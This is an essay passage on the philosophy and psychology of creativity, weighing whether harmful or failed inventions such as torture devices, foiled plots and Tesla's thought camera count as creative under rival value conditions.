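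Suppose furniture makers have always designed chairs by varying a square seat with a leg at each corner, and one in a billion of their designs hangs from the ceiling. Then a designer starts by asking what could hold up a sitting person, and one in a thousand of the resulting designs hangs from the ceiling. The new framework has made the hanging seat a million times more likely. For a workshop producing ten designs a day, the expected wait for a hanging seat falls from about 270,000 years to a hundred days.

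Creativity belongs first to a new way of designing, and a chair is creative because it was designed that way. Creativity also depends on what came before. *Creativity Refined*, a later chapter by Dorin and Korb (2012), illustrates this with chairs. If the radical approach had come first, the four-legged chair would have been the creative one.

Random typing fails this test even though its results are extremely improbable. A given string of twenty random letters has about one chance in 20 billion billion billion, which makes it far less likely than the hanging seat. But random typing was available yesterday and gave the string the same chance then, so the ratio of the new probability to the old one is one, and nothing creative has happened. The test accounts for gibberish better than a requirement of imagination or intention does, because its result doesn't depend on whether the typist pictured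 the letters first or chose them on purpose.

The explanation covers only gibberish made in a familiar way. In 1920 the Dadaist Tristan Tzara suggested making a poem by cutting up a newspaper article, shaking the words in a bag and copying them in the order they came out. Very few earlier ways of writing poems would have produced anything similar. By Dorin and Korb's standard, Tzara was therefore creative, but somebody who follows his recipe today is not. That seems right, and we can reach this conclusion without judging the poems.

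Dorin and Korb expect critics to cite random computer programs as counterexamples to their account. The program Racter, for example, filled sentence templates with randomly chosen words and produced lines such as "I am a computer, not some lamb or chicken or beef." Readers found this original at first and then boring. Critics would argue that Racter should have succeeded if creativity were just a matter of producing the improbable. Dorin and Korb reply that this kind of randomness has a narrow range, which readers soon exhaust. After a few pages, readers expect odd sentences from Racter, so another one no longer comes from a new framework. They compare Racter with Mozart's dice game for composing minuets, which worked because Mozart constrained the possible results so tightly that he left little to chance.

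The reply explains why readers got bored, but it also commits Dorin and Korb to saying that Racter, or at least whoever introduced its method, was creative at first, which they can accept. A harder question is how to describe the results. If chairs are described atom by atom, every chair has a probability of practically zero under every framework, and the ratio means nothing. Dorin and Korb answer that people always compare things at a limited resolution, set by how finely they can measure and by what people in their culture pay attention to. This is reasonable, but it makes the ratio depend on the description. "A seat that hangs from the ceiling" and "a wicker seat that hangs from the ceiling by one chain" will give different numbers for the same object.

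A failed invention can score well because the score doesn't depend on whether it works. The difficulty is finding the earlier frameworks. Tesla proposed photographing thoughts on the retina. The physiologist Wilhelm Kühne had developed images from the retinas of dead rabbits in the 1870s, and people had hoped to identify murderers by photographing their victims' eyes. Given that background, pointing a camera at the eye was a much more likely idea in 1933 than it seems now. The thought camera is still creative, but less so than a reader who knows only Tesla's proposal would suppose.

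Dorin and Korb's definition counts some lucky accidents as creative but not others. They hold that how someone finds a new framework has no bearing on whether it is creative, so the search may be mechanical or even random. If the sadist's wiring fault leaves him with a machine that reliably inflicts a pain no earlier machine was likely to cause, the machine counts as creative, as does Goodyear's process. A fluke that nobody can repeat introduces no framework and doesn't count. This result is strange for anyone who thinks of creativity as an achievement, since the sadist gets credit for keeping a broken machine. Dorin and Korb welcome it because they want to leave room for creative evolution. They would not have to call the pattern of stones on the beach creative, though, since wind and waves are a very old framework.

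They also tested the definition in image-making software, and report that it matched users' perceptions of creativity in a survey. None of the images could hurt anybody or fail to work, so the survey doesn't show whether people would still agree with the definition about a useless or cruel invention.

### Ranking products

A researcher can use any of these definitions to sort products into creative and uncreative, though some of the results will be odd. Ranking products by creativity is harder. Suppose a psychologist asks a hundred people how to keep barnacles off a ship's hull. Fifty suggest scraping it, one suggests giving it the texture of shark skin, and one suggests singing to the barnacles. If the psychologist ranks the ideas by rarity alone, the shark skin and the singing tie as the most creative.

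In *Defining Creativity*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton breaks the tie by including usefulness. He scores an idea by the formula c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), where p is the probability that the person would have the idea, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the person knew its usefulness in advance. All three range from zero to one. If the shark skin has a probability of 0.01, a usefulness of 0.8 and prior knowledge of 0.3, it scores about 0.55. Scraping, with values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, scores 0.045. Singing scores zero whatever its other values are, because its usefulness is zero.

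The formula has its own drawback, because it gives all complete failures the same score of zero. If usefulness means that a machine flies, Leonardo's flapping wings score the same as a page of random letters, which is the result that made people want to drop value. A researcher has to choose between a score that doesn't distinguish Leonardo's wings from random letters and one that doesn't distinguish shark skin from singing, or find a more discerning measure of novelty.

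Hills and Bird offer a way to rank creativity in principle, by the number, originality and imaginativeness of the ideas, and the shark skin might well rank highest on imaginativeness. But a psychologist with a hundred answer sheets sees one idea from each person and none of the ones they rejected. Dorin and Korb's ratio would be ideal if anybody knew the probabilities, but nobody knows how often the old ways of thinking about hulls would have led to shark skin. The ratio also fails for the greatest inventions. Dorin and Korb say that earlier mathematics could not have produced the results of negative numbers or of the square root of minus one at all. The old probability is therefore zero in both cases, so both innovations come out as infinitely creative and neither can be ranked above the other.

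Many psychologists avoid the problem by asking experts. *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* describes the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which the score is the combined judgment of people who know the field and doesn't depend on any theory of creativity. This is convenient for most purposes but awkward for a researcher who has dropped value from the definition on principle, because a marine engineer asked which barnacle idea is most creative will probably consider whether each one would work. The researcher could tell the engineer to ignore that, but would then have to check that the engineer had done so.

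Dorin and Korb suggest defining creativity separately from value, then combining the two as needed to describe valued or disvalued creativity. In practice, this means giving each product two scores, one for creativity and one for value, which is adequate for a psychologist. A shipping company with money to test only one idea has to pick a single winner, so it must decide how much originality makes up for a poor chance of working. Sánchez-Dorado argues in *Novel & worthy* that science is like the shipping company in this respect, because scientists who call a model creative are already judging it worth something.

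## Judging value by the maker's goal or by the kind of thing made

Leaving value out of the definition causes problems, and most philosophers and psychologists prefer to keep a value condition that can account for the torture device. A few keep the condition at full strength and deny that harmful inventions are creative. Others weaken it, requiring only that an invention achieve its maker's purpose, or be an effective means to some end, or be good as the kind of thing it is. The torture device meets each of these weaker conditions. Inventions that fail are harder to account for, especially a clever plot that somebody stops in time.

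### Denying that harmful inventions are creative

Novitz defended the strong condition twice. In 1999 he required that whoever performs a creative act intend it to have "real value to some people", and that the act be capable of having that value. Livingston asks whether the torturer is one of these people. If he is, the device meets the condition, and the condition is far too weak for anyone who wants "creative" to be a term of praise. If he isn't, anyone who considers the device creative has a counterexample, and Novitz needs an independent reason to think they are wrong.

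In 2003 he argued that creating and destroying exclude each other by definition, and that deliberately harmful acts are destructive and so cannot be creative. Livingston accepts the first claim only in a narrow form, that nobody can create and destroy the same thing in the same sense at the same time. A sculptor, for example, creates a statue and destroys a block of marble. The second claim confuses harm with destruction. Livingston cites Kieran's objection that it is good to destroy some bad things, such as smallpox. When vaccine ran short in Nigeria in 1966, health workers tracked down each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it instead of the whole population. This was a new idea for destroying the disease, and it could not count as creative if destruction ruled out creativity.

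The psychologist Robert Sternberg makes a similar argument by appealing to wisdom. He recommends that schools "assess and teach for wisdom" together with intelligence and creativity. Pearson reads him as holding that anyone who sees value in a harmful invention lacks wisdom, so their judgment that it is creative doesn't count. The recommendation is sensible, but if creativity already included wisdom, schools would not need to teach the two side by side. It is also not unwise to notice that a torture device works, and few people who call it creative unwisely conclude that it is therefore good to have.

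### Whether creativity is a virtue

Virtue theorists have a more developed reason for excluding the torturer. Gaut and Kieran (2018), in *Philosophising About Creativity*, name several philosophers who count creativity as a virtue, or as something composed of virtues. Linda Zagzebski takes intellectual virtues to be admirable, well-motivated traits that reliably lead to knowledge. For Christine Swanton, virtues are good qualities of character that respond in good ways to things of independent value. If creativity is a virtue in either sense, the ingenious torturer lacks it. Some followers of Aristotle would add that nobody fully has one virtue without the others, so a cruel man would lack creativity whatever he invented.

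Livingston objects that this begs the question, since anyone who thinks that a torturer can be creative will already doubt that creativity is a virtue. He also points out that Aristotle has a better category for it, cleverness, which the *Nicomachean Ethics* defines as the ability to find and carry out the steps that lead to whatever goal a person has. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good goals, so villains can be clever without being wise. Creativity could have the same status as cleverness. Livingston claims only that nobody has shown otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the virtue theorist but doesn't settle whether creativity is a virtue.

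Gaut argues more directly, from motives. According to Aristotle, a person acts justly only if he chooses the just act for its own sake. Likewise, if we learn that a donor gave money only to impress his friends, we conclude that he wasn't being generous. But if we learn that a painter made beautiful pictures only for fame, we may admire her less and still think she was creative. In this respect creativity is more like politeness than generosity, since a person can be polite with an ulterior motive.

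Kieran's answer draws on psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1973 experiment in which children made less creative drawings when researchers offered them a prize, and later work led the psychologist Teresa Amabile to conclude that enjoying an activity for itself favours creativity. But the evidence is mixed. In another experiment, psychology students who were offered money thought up more creative titles for short stories, and one historian believes that Polish codebreakers got further with the German Enigma cipher than the French did because they were more afraid of a German invasion. Gaut's main point would hold even if love of the work always helped people to be creative. That would show only that the motive helps cause creativity, whereas an act needs the right motive to be generous at all.

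Kieran therefore separates minimal creativity, which can have any motive, from exemplary creativity, which requires valuing creative activity for its own sake, and claims only that the exemplary kind is a virtue. Gaut thinks this concedes that creativity itself is not a virtue, since there is no minimal generosity without a good motive. For judging inventions, Kieran's concession is enough. The torturer can have minimal creativity, and whether he also deserves admiration is a separate question.

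Katherine Hawley's virtue-based view is more lenient toward failed inventions. As Gaut and Kieran summarise it, a creative product must have creative value, but that value may consist only in the fact that its new features came from a creditable exercise of certain virtues. She models this on a theory of knowledge in which a known answer, unlike an equally true lucky guess, is to the thinker's credit. Leonardo's flapping wings can pass this test. Whether the torturer's invention passes depends on which virtues Hawley requires, because persistence and open-mindedness are compatible with cruelty but kindness is not. But the test gives a judge no way to check a product's value independently of the process, because that value follows automatically once the judge decides that the inventor's thinking was creditable.

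### Achieving the maker's purpose

Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley (2008), in *Malevolent Creativity*, argue that people who set out to harm others can be creative, rejecting the traditional view that creativity has to benefit society. Their functional model keeps the value condition but judges value by the maker's needs. A novel product must be relevant and effective, which means that it must satisfy "the need for which it was created". A novel attack can therefore count as creative even for its victims, who recognise that it did what the attackers wanted but find nothing good in it.

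Judging value by the maker's goal is practical because an investigator can often find out what the maker was trying to do and whether they succeeded without first agreeing on what is good for the world. The torture device easily meets this standard because it does what its maker intended.

Gaut objects that if a plan's value lies in achieving its purpose, then terrorists whose plan the police discover the night before the attack have not been creative, although they did the same thinking as terrorists who succeeded. Gaut suggests that their creativity lay in thinking up the idea, not in carrying it out.

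The Trojan horse raises the same problem. In the *Odyssey*, the Trojans have dragged the horse into their city and are arguing about whether to cut it open, throw it off the cliff, or leave it standing as an offering to the gods. They leave it standing. Had they cut it open, the Greeks would have failed completely, and on the functional model their trick would not have been creative. The model therefore makes the quality of the Greeks' idea depend on how the Trojans settled an argument. Cropley and colleagues also distinguish functional creativity from aesthetic creativity, and write that a product without relevance and effectiveness is "merely aesthetic". The failed horse would then be merely aesthetic, which is a strange description of a trick meant to capture a city.

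A defender could point out that Cropley and Cropley, in *Creativity and Crime*, describe creativity as generating novelty "in order to achieve goals" that are relevant and useful for the purposes of whoever generates it. That can be read as a requirement about what the maker aims at, and a foiled plotter has an aim just as a successful one does. But Hills and Bird quote another sentence from the same book, in which the novelty has to deal "effectively with a problem or need". On this reading, a foiled plot is creative by the first sentence but not by the second.

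Both wordings have problems. If aiming at a goal is enough, the condition excludes almost nothing, since nearly everyone who deliberately makes something new has a goal. If the maker has to succeed, the condition excludes the foiled plot but still admits some original nonsense. For example, a pupil who answers 7,363,474 when the teacher asks for the sum of 12 and 12 succeeds if his purpose was to give an answer that nobody else in the class would give. The psychologists could reply that his purpose isn't relevant to the task. But the teacher set the task, so value would no longer depend only on what the maker wants. Someone could exclude the torture device in the same way, by saying that the torturer's purpose isn't relevant to any task worth setting.

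It can also be hard to say what the maker's purpose was. A bomber may want to kill, frighten a city and attract recruits, and a plot that the police stop can still frighten a city. Whether the plot failed depends on which aim the judge picks. The same problem arises with real attacks.

### Being an effective means

Livingston also relates value to an end, but he judges actions and the means people use in them. On his account, an action is minimally creative if a person succeeds in it by a means she has never used for that kind of action before, and if her use of that means doesn't depend on knowing that somebody else had already used it for the same thing. The action's end can be good, bad or indifferent.

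By this condition, the high jumpers Fosbury and Brill were both creative, since each found a new way over the bar and succeeded with it. Brumel was not, because he kept to the straddle. Livingston adds a variation in which Brill hears about Fosbury's jump, forgets it, and later comes up with the same jump because of an unconscious memory of his. She would then not be original, since her jump would depend on what she once knew about his.

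The formula's result depends on how one describes the kind of action. Suppose the kind is "clearing a bar at 2.23 metres". Nobody had done that before, so Brumel's jump was the first time he had used the straddle for it, and he can't have been relying on anybody else's having done it. The formula would then count his jump as creative, which is the result Livingston was trying to avoid. Livingston has to describe the action more broadly, as high jumping. He is aware of the general problem, and notes that Erich Segal's *Love Story* was the first best-selling romance by a classics professor at Yale, which has no bearing on how creative it is. But the formula doesn't specify how broad the description should be.

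Gaut raised a different worry with Livingston, that people can also be creative in their choice of ends. For example, someone may have been the first person to value friendship for its own sake. Livingston doubts that merely coming to value something is a creative achievement if the person finds no new way of bringing it about. This seems right for friendship. It also helps with evil inventions, because it implies that a man who thinks of a new cruelty but never acts on it has not yet performed a creative action.

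#### Failures that partly work

The condition that the action must succeed looks too strict, because people often speak of creative failures. Livingston answers that these failures always succeed in part. For example, an early flying machine might get off the ground, which most of its predecessors never did, and then crash because the pilot has no adequate way to steer. The flight as a whole fails, but the attempt to generate lift succeeds, and Livingston thinks this is the only reason to call the machine creative.

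This account fits that machine well. It fits Leonardo's flapping wings less well, because they could not have lifted a man and have no working part that would explain why people find the drawings so inventive. The part that works must also be the new part, because excellent wheels on a flying machine whose wings don't work would make the machine partly effective without making the wings creative.

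Livingston supports the success condition with an imaginary chess opening. Somebody works out an elaborate system of advancing the rook's and bishop's pawns, which nobody has tried because it loses to a moderately skilful opponent. He expects us to agree that the system is not creative, and says this is because it is useless for the inventor's goal.

But pushing pawns at the side of the board is both useless and rather dull, so it is hard to tell which stops us from calling it creative. A fairer test would be an opening built around a startling queen sacrifice, which wins games for ten years until somebody finds the refutation. Chess players would very likely call it creative during those years and afterwards. Livingston can allow this, since the opening did win games. But if the inventor's first opponent had seen the refutation during the game, and the inventor had never played the opening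 again, it would never have succeeded. It would be surprising if that made it any less creative, since the idea is the same.

Grant's account seems to me to handle this pair of chess cases better. He requires, in Livingston's summary, that the person could plausibly believe that the idea had a reasonable chance of contributing significantly to the thing's value, and that the idea was neither derivative nor obvious. The queen sacrifice passes even if it fails in its first game, because a strong player could reasonably have expected it to work. The pawn system does not pass, because a little thought shows that it loses. Livingston explicitly rejects this kind of test, and holds that an inventor's belief in a means is not enough unless the means is somewhat effective.

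The opposite worry is that Livingston's condition is too weak. He imagines a novice who wants to lose at chess and works out that he should bring his king out early, which is quite effective against an opponent who is trying to win. Livingston calls this mildly creative, since creativity comes in degrees. A stricter judge could require an innovation to work better than what most people in the relevant group would come up with, in which case the novice isn't creative if most novices would find something as good. Livingston leaves open whether to adopt this stricter condition, but remarks that it won't appeal to anyone who thinks average performances are usually a little creative. Similarly, a torturer who adds one obvious refinement to his equipment is slightly creative on the weak condition and not creative on the strict one, and his cruelty makes no difference to either result.

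### Good of its kind

In *The value of creativity* (2018), Gaut defends his own version of the value condition, which relies on a distinction that the philosopher Peter Geach drew in 1956. A red car is both red and a car, but a good burglar need not be good. He is good only attributively, which means by the standards for burglars. Something is good predicatively if it is good without reference to a kind.

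Gaut holds that creativity is a disposition of agents to produce new things that are valuable of their kind, using their know-how and their sensitivity to reasons. A torture device can meet this condition because it can be good as a torture device. It does not follow that creativity in making it is good, because torture is not a valuable kind of thing. Gaut therefore calls creativity a conditional value, meaning that it is valuable only in some circumstances.

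The account deals well with Gaut's own counterexample. A terrorist plan has to be good only as a terrorist plan, and a good plan remains good even if the police discover it. As Pearson points out, the plan doesn't even have to be valuable for the terrorists. The Greeks' horse was a good way of getting soldiers into a walled city, whatever the Trojans decided to do with it. Effectiveness still matters, because a judge must have some idea of how likely the plan was to work, but the judgment doesn't depend on whether it did work.

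#### Which kind counts

Hills and Bird object that everything belongs to many kinds. They add that the most relevant kind is usually the one the maker had in mind, but that this doesn't help Gaut. Their example is a rack that its maker meant as a torture device. It kills too quickly to be any good as one, but inventing it still took creativity.

Gaut could choose a different kind. A machine that kills quickly might be an efficient means of execution. But if being good of any kind is enough, the condition is useless, because a flying machine that never flies may be good as firewood. Judging an invention by the kind its maker intended also causes trouble with successes. In 1968 Spencer Silver, a chemist at the American company 3M, was trying to make a very strong glue and got one that hardly stuck. A few years later a colleague saw a use for it, and it ended up on the back of Post-it notes.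 Silver's glue wasn't creative if we judge it as a strong glue, though perhaps it was if we judge it as the weak glue that proved useful.

Pearson finds the objection about many kinds convincing and concludes that it is practically impossible to establish objectively which kind to judge a product by. That seems too strong. People nearly always know what a thing is supposed to do, and when they don't, they can say which kind they have in mind. Gaut and Kieran note that someone may be creative for a twelve-year-old, and that a judgment can be relative to a period or a tradition. Many adjectives work this way. "Tall" is useful even though a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. A judge can answer the objection by naming the kind, for example by calling an invention creative as a method of execution but hopeless as a method of torture.

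She hasn't answered the objection from the failed device, because Hills and Bird's torturer was trying to build a torture device, and we want to credit him for that attempt. The reply to the foiled plot was that the plan was good and only its execution went wrong, which doesn't help here because the torturer's plan was itself bad. Gaut might say that the new rack was a good thing to try, given what the torturer knew. This would bring him close to Grant's requirement of a reasonable chance. Or he might look for some new part that worked, as Livingston does. Some failed inventions will have neither merit but still strike people as inventive, as Tesla's thought camera does, so they remain counterexamples.

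#### Devices that heal and hurt

Brainard also objects to Gaut's separate claim that creativity is predicatively good only when it makes something good of a good kind. On this view, creativity in medicine is valuable but creativity in torture isn't. Brainard replies that many kinds, such as political speeches, are neither good nor bad. If Gaut relaxed his rule to require only that the kind not be bad, the creativity in a persuasive speech defending an injustice would count as good just because it made the speech more persuasive.

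Other things belong to both a good kind and a bad kind. Brainard mentions halo braces, which hold a patient's head and neck still with a ring fixed to the skull, and devices that give electric shocks. She says both are medical devices and torture devices. The same ingenuity in the design may make such a device better for both doctors and torturers. If being good of one good kind is enough, then the ingenuity is good even when a torturer uses the device, and Gaut is unlikely to accept that.

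These are serious difficulties for Gaut's account of when creativity is a good thing, but they don't affect his test for whether something is creative. Brainard more or less grants this when she says that belonging to several kinds is no problem for assessing attributive value. The shock device can be creative both as a medical device and as a torture device. Whether anyone should be glad of it depends on who has it and how they use it, and no list of good and bad kinds can settle that in advance.

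Brainard also takes Gaut to hold that creativity makes a thing better of its kind, so that a creative screenplay is better than an otherwise equal uncreative one. Grant, in *Creativity as an Artistic Merit*, accepts something like this for art, and thinks Joyce's *Ulysses* is a good novel partly because it is creative. But he says that creativity doesn't make an explanation better. An explanation is better if it is true or covers more of the facts, and a dull one can do that. Likewise, two torture machines that cause the same pain serve the torturer equally well, even if one is a copy. This is an objection to the claim that creativity makes a thing better of its kind, but not to the weaker claim that a creative thing must be good of its kind, which is all the value condition needs.

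### Value for the maker

One could also ask whether the invention was good for its maker, which is different from asking whether it achieved his purpose. A burglar who opens a safe by an ingenious new method and then spends ten years in prison has achieved his purpose but is worse off. Livingston observes that many of the creative crimes in police reports were self-defeating for the criminals in the long run.

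Hills and Bird consider two meanings of "good for the maker." One is that the work satisfies him. They object by citing Brahms, who by his own account destroyed some twenty string quartets before he published any, and the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins, presenting both as artists who were dissatisfied with their work. But Hopkins burned his poems in 1868 because he thought that writing poetry would interfere with his religious vocation. That makes him a rather better example for them, since he could have thought the poems very good and still not wanted to have written them.

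Brahms is a weaker example than he first seems, because his standards were so high that we learn little from his failure to meet them. If a quartet disappoints its composer but teaches him something, it still has some value for him. Livingston's second sadist is a stronger example, because he gets what he craves and never values it.

Alternatively, the work might have to make its maker's life go better, whether or not he likes it. A defender could argue that whatever a person makes creatively is an achievement, and that achievements are always good for the person. Hills and Bird don't see why a false theory that leads nowhere should count as an achievement, unless we define everything creative as an achievement, which makes the argument circular. They add that people can procrastinate creatively. Someone who puts off his tax return by inventing an elaborate new way of arranging his books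 has hardly achieved anything and is not obviously better off.

They claim that perfecting methods of torment does the torturer no good. In a note, they say that such an achievement may not be in his interests overall, because it is so bad for him in other ways. But the value condition requires only some value, and an achievement that is bad for him overall can still be good for him in one respect.

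This test is awkward to apply to an invention. The judge has to know a good deal about the inventor's feelings or the rest of his life, and the result may change when the inventor does. If the value lies in his satisfaction, a torturer who repents in old age and wishes he had never built his machine would make it less creative.

### Verdicts on a working device and a foiled plot

The tests treat failed plots differently depending on why they failed. The police may stop a plan that would otherwise have worked, or one that was never going to work because the plotters had misunderstood something basic. The verdicts below assume that the device and the plots are new and that somebody thought them up on purpose.

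| Test | Torture device that works | Sound plot that the police stop | Plot that could never have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| It achieves the maker's purpose | Creative | Not creative, unless it achieved some other purpose | Not creative, with the same exception |
| It is an effective means to the end | Creative | Creative only in new parts that succeeded | Usually not creative |
| It is good of its kind | Creative | Creative as a plan | Not creative as a plan |
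| The maker could reasonably expect it to work | Creative | Creative, if the plotters had grounds for confidence | Creative only if the mistake was a reasonable one |
| It is good for the maker | Depends on the torturer | Usually not creative | Usually not creative |

The disagreement over the sound plot comes largely from the word "effective". A fire extinguisher that has hung unused for ten years is an effective means of putting out fires, because it would put one out. In this sense a sound plot is effective even though the police stopped it. Livingston's formula and the functional model both exclude this sense, since the formula requires a successful performance and the model requires the product to satisfy a need. Either could be changed to require only that the invention would have worked in the circumstances its maker had reason to expect, and both would then give the same verdict as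 Gaut on the foiled plot and the Trojan horse. The change would not help with the rack that kills too quickly, which did everything it could do and was still a bad idea.

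## Other kinds of value: understanding, surprise and praise built into the word

A rack that kills its victims too quickly is no good as a torture device, and its maker didn't get what he wanted. Anyone who thinks it is creative and wants to keep the value condition has to find some other value in it. Brainard looks for that value in what the maker learned. Sánchez-Dorado thinks calling something creative always gives it some credit, even when it is a crime. Pearson looks at the feelings of the person judging the rack. All three accept that the value may be tiny compared with the harm.

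### What the inventor learns

Brainard defines creativity as successful exploration, partly because artists and scientists often describe their work that way. Matisse said that an artist is an explorer, and Alexander Graham Bell advised scientists to leave the beaten track now and then and "dive into the woods". By exploration she means deliberately looking for something new without a plan that settles in advance how to find it. A tourist on a guided tour isn't exploring, and neither is a cook who follows a recipe exactly. Gaut similarly holds that nobody who makes something creatively knows beforehand both exactly what she is aiming at and exactly how to get there.

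Her argument for a value condition builds on that principle.

1. Whoever creates something starts out partly ignorant of what she will make or how she will make it.
2. So she learns something by making it.
3. To learn something is to gain knowledge or understanding, which has epistemic value.
4. So every creative act has some epistemic value, however useless or wicked it is otherwise.

Brainard argues that Tesla's thought camera is not a counterexample, even though it rested on a mistake about the retina. She points out that Tesla's interview consists largely of conditional claims. If a thought puts an image on the retina, then suitable lighting should let us photograph it, and if we can photograph it, we can project it and read minds. These conditionals can be true even though the starting assumption is false. She calls this a how-possibly explanation, which shows how something could happen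 given what a person already believes. Tesla came to understand how mind-reading would be possible if he were right about the eye.

Hills and Bird count the camera as worthless because it led to no scientific knowledge or understanding. The dispute is therefore over whether understanding what would follow from a falsehood has any value. Sometimes it does, as in Saccheri's work on the parallel postulate. But an astrologer who invents a new way of casting horoscopes also understands what we could learn from the planets if they ruled our lives, and he seems to have gained little. Brainard can agree, because she claims only that Tesla's gain had some value, "perhaps modest".

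Brainard compares the ingenious serial killer with an imagined detective who stops him by creatively anticipating his moves. In her view, both now understand how someone could stalk and kill people in this way, and their understanding has the same epistemic value whether it is used to murder or to prevent murder. She agrees with Hills and Bird that the killer's creativity makes his actions morally worse, and worse overall, but denies that it makes them worse in every respect.

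The comparison works only if the detective's understanding is worth something apart from its use in catching the killer. Someone could object that if the killer had already died of a heart attack, knowing his methods would have been worth nothing. Brainard relies on the view, which she says is standard among epistemologists, that knowledge and understanding have value of their own even when they are useless or do harm. A reader who rejects that view has no reason to accept her conclusion about the killer.

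Even if creativity always brings understanding, as Brainard says, a copycat who learns a method of killing from a newspaper ends up with the same understanding as the man who invented it. This is consistent with Brainard's claim, which doesn't rule out other sources of understanding, but it means that a judge can't use understanding to tell the inventive killer from the copycat.

#### Searches that find nothing

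Brainard holds that creativity is successful exploration, so she has to allow that exploration can fail. She describes a comedian who thinks of a joke, writes it down, and then realises that she heard it in somebody else's act. The comedian tried to explore but only returned to a joke she already knew, so she wasn't creative.

This seems right, but the comedian failed because the joke wasn't new to her, so the example doesn't show what to say about a search that is new and still finds nothing. Suppose a man spends a year designing a wheel with shifting weights that he believes will turn forever, and dies before he can build it. He learned nothing about how to get endless motion. If a successful exploration has to find what the explorer was looking for, his wheel isn't creative, but neither is the thought camera, because Tesla never found a way to read minds. If learning anything at all is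 enough, the man succeeded, because he learned a good deal about arranging weights on a wheel. Brainard must mean that learning anything is enough, and it is hard to think of a deliberate and new piece of work that would fail that standard.

In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, a companion paper on whether AI systems can be creative, Brainard argues for a stricter requirement, that creativity requires curiosity. She describes curiosity as a motivation to pursue epistemic goods such as knowledge. The sadist wants to find out how to cause pain only because he wants to cause it. If that counts as curiosity, the requirement excludes almost no human inventors. If curiosity means wanting knowledge for its own sake, the requirement excludes the sadist, but also an engineer who designs an ingenious valve because she needs to get paid.

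### Praise that comes with the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "creative" with "progress". People call a change progress only if they think it is for the better, and on this view they call something new creative only if they think it is good. Praise would then be part of the word's meaning.

Sánchez-Dorado develops this idea by treating "creative" as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Her main example is "dogmatic". Someone who calls Maria dogmatic is saying that she holds strong beliefs and criticising the way she holds them. People who approve of her firmness choose another word. Similarly, Sánchez-Dorado says, nobody who thought Leonardo's flying machines completely worthless would call them creative.

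She also argues that the two parts of the concept are entangled, so nobody can check them separately. As an example of unentangled parts, she borrows the invented word "gred" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, which describes something that is good and red. A gred mitten is red and keeps the hand warm, but its colour has nothing to do with its warmth. "Creative" is different because the value people see in a creative design lies in its particular kind of newness. Theorists who try to describe the newness alone tend to use words such as "original", which already sound approving.

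On this account, a creative thing is "valuable-in-a-way". The value is limited, depends on the standards of some community, and need not include truth or practical success. In science, a creative model at least clarifies a tradition by showing what people in the field had been assuming. Sánchez-Dorado's example is the MONIAC, a 1949 machine in which water ran through tanks and pipes to represent money moving through an economy. Economists built very few hydraulic models afterwards, but this one let them watch their assumptions at work. Leonardo's drawings similarly helped to show that people are too weak for their weight to fly by flapping, though they might glide.

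Sánchez-Dorado applies the same test to crimes. A creative crime is new in a way that helps people see how earlier crimes of that sort worked, and perhaps how to commit such crimes more effectively. Calling a crime creative doesn't mean approving of it or admiring the criminal.

#### Elegant murders and reluctant admissions

People who think "creative" is a neutral word often point out that it applies to crimes. Sánchez-Dorado replies that people also say that a murderer planned rigorously, or that a method of execution was elegant, and nobody concludes that rigour and elegance are neutral. This is a good reply to that argument, but there is another way to explain the rigorous murderer. We value rigour because it usually helps people do worthwhile things, and it does no good when it helps somebody commit murder. *Against creativity* takes a similar view of creativity, that it has instrumental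 value at most, and only in the right circumstances. So the comparison with rigour doesn't favour her account over Hills and Bird's.

Her other evidence is that people say they have to "admit" or "concede" that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were creative. She argues that this reluctance would make no sense if the word carried no credit. But people feel the same reluctance about other words. When Susan Sontag wrote in the *New Yorker* that September that the hijackers were not cowards, many readers were furious, although she had called courage "a morally neutral virtue". Many people would also hesitate to say that the attacks succeeded. There, the credit they are reluctant to give is for effectiveness, which is all that Livingston asks of a creative act. The reluctance is therefore evidence that "creative" is not completely neutral, but it doesn't show that the word gives the kind of credit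 Sánchez-Dorado describes.

A more precise test is to try to cancel the praise. "It was progress, but nothing got better" sounds like a contradiction, while "It was a creative swindle, and I don't mean that as a compliment" sounds fine. So "creative" doesn't carry praise in the way "progress" does. Sánchez-Dorado could fairly answer that the speaker has withdrawn only the moral praise, and that "It was a creative swindle, but there was nothing ingenious about it" does sound contradictory. But Hills and Bird would accept that too, since they agree that creative swindles are ingenious and deny only that the ingenuity is good.

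In *Creativity Without Agency*, Currie and Turner argue that we lose little by separating creativity from praiseworthiness, because evolution is not an agent and yet shows many of the characteristics, and much of the value, that we associate with creativity. If they are right, a thing can have creative value even if nobody deserves credit for it. This is compatible with Sánchez-Dorado's view, because she attributes merit to the crime's newness and expressly denies that we need to feel moral esteem for the criminal.

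### Surprise, and the reactions to 9/11

Pearson thinks the debate about evil inventions started from the untested assumption that people who call them creative see nothing good in them. He tests it on the 9/11 attacks, which psychologists had used as an example of something creative that the people judging it considered wholly bad.

A few days after the attacks, the German composer Karlheinz Stockhausen called them "the greatest work of art imaginable for the whole cosmos" and said that composers were nothing by comparison. A year later the British artist Damien Hirst said the event was "kind of an artwork in its own right", wicked but devised for its visual impact. Both men apologised and partly retracted their remarks. Stockhausen also protested that he had been talking about a work of Lucifer, a character in his operas. Pearson thinks both remarks grossly overstate the positive side of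 the event, but he doesn't find them unintelligible. He notes that both men marvelled at something nobody had thought possible. The novelist Ian McEwan, who wasn't praising anything, described following the news "in a state of sickened wonderment".

Long before, in their writing on the sublime, Burke, Kant and Schiller observed that overwhelming danger or terror can produce a similar mixture of feelings, something close to pleasure. Kant called it a "negative delight", nearer to admiration than to enjoyment. Pearson suggests that a much weaker form of the same feeling accompanies any judgment that something is creative, even when the thing is a fraud or a torture device.

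Pearson's argument for this starts from a disagreement between Boden and Gaut. Boden requires creative things to be surprising as well as new and valuable. Gaut objects that the surprise condition adds nothing, because a thing counts as original only if its newness strikes us, which already means it surprises us. Pearson agrees and adds that this kind of surprise is related to wonder and is worth having, so anything strikingly original gives the person judging it something of value. He accepts that the value condition then "appears to be superfluous", since anything original enough meets it automatically.

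His account is left with two conditions. The judge must find the thing so original that she has to adjust her ideas to take it in, and she must have good reason to believe that somebody made it on purpose and without copying. The second condition excludes the Alps, however astonishing they are at first sight, and a cowpat that happens to look like the *Mona Lisa*.

#### Whether the feeling is always there

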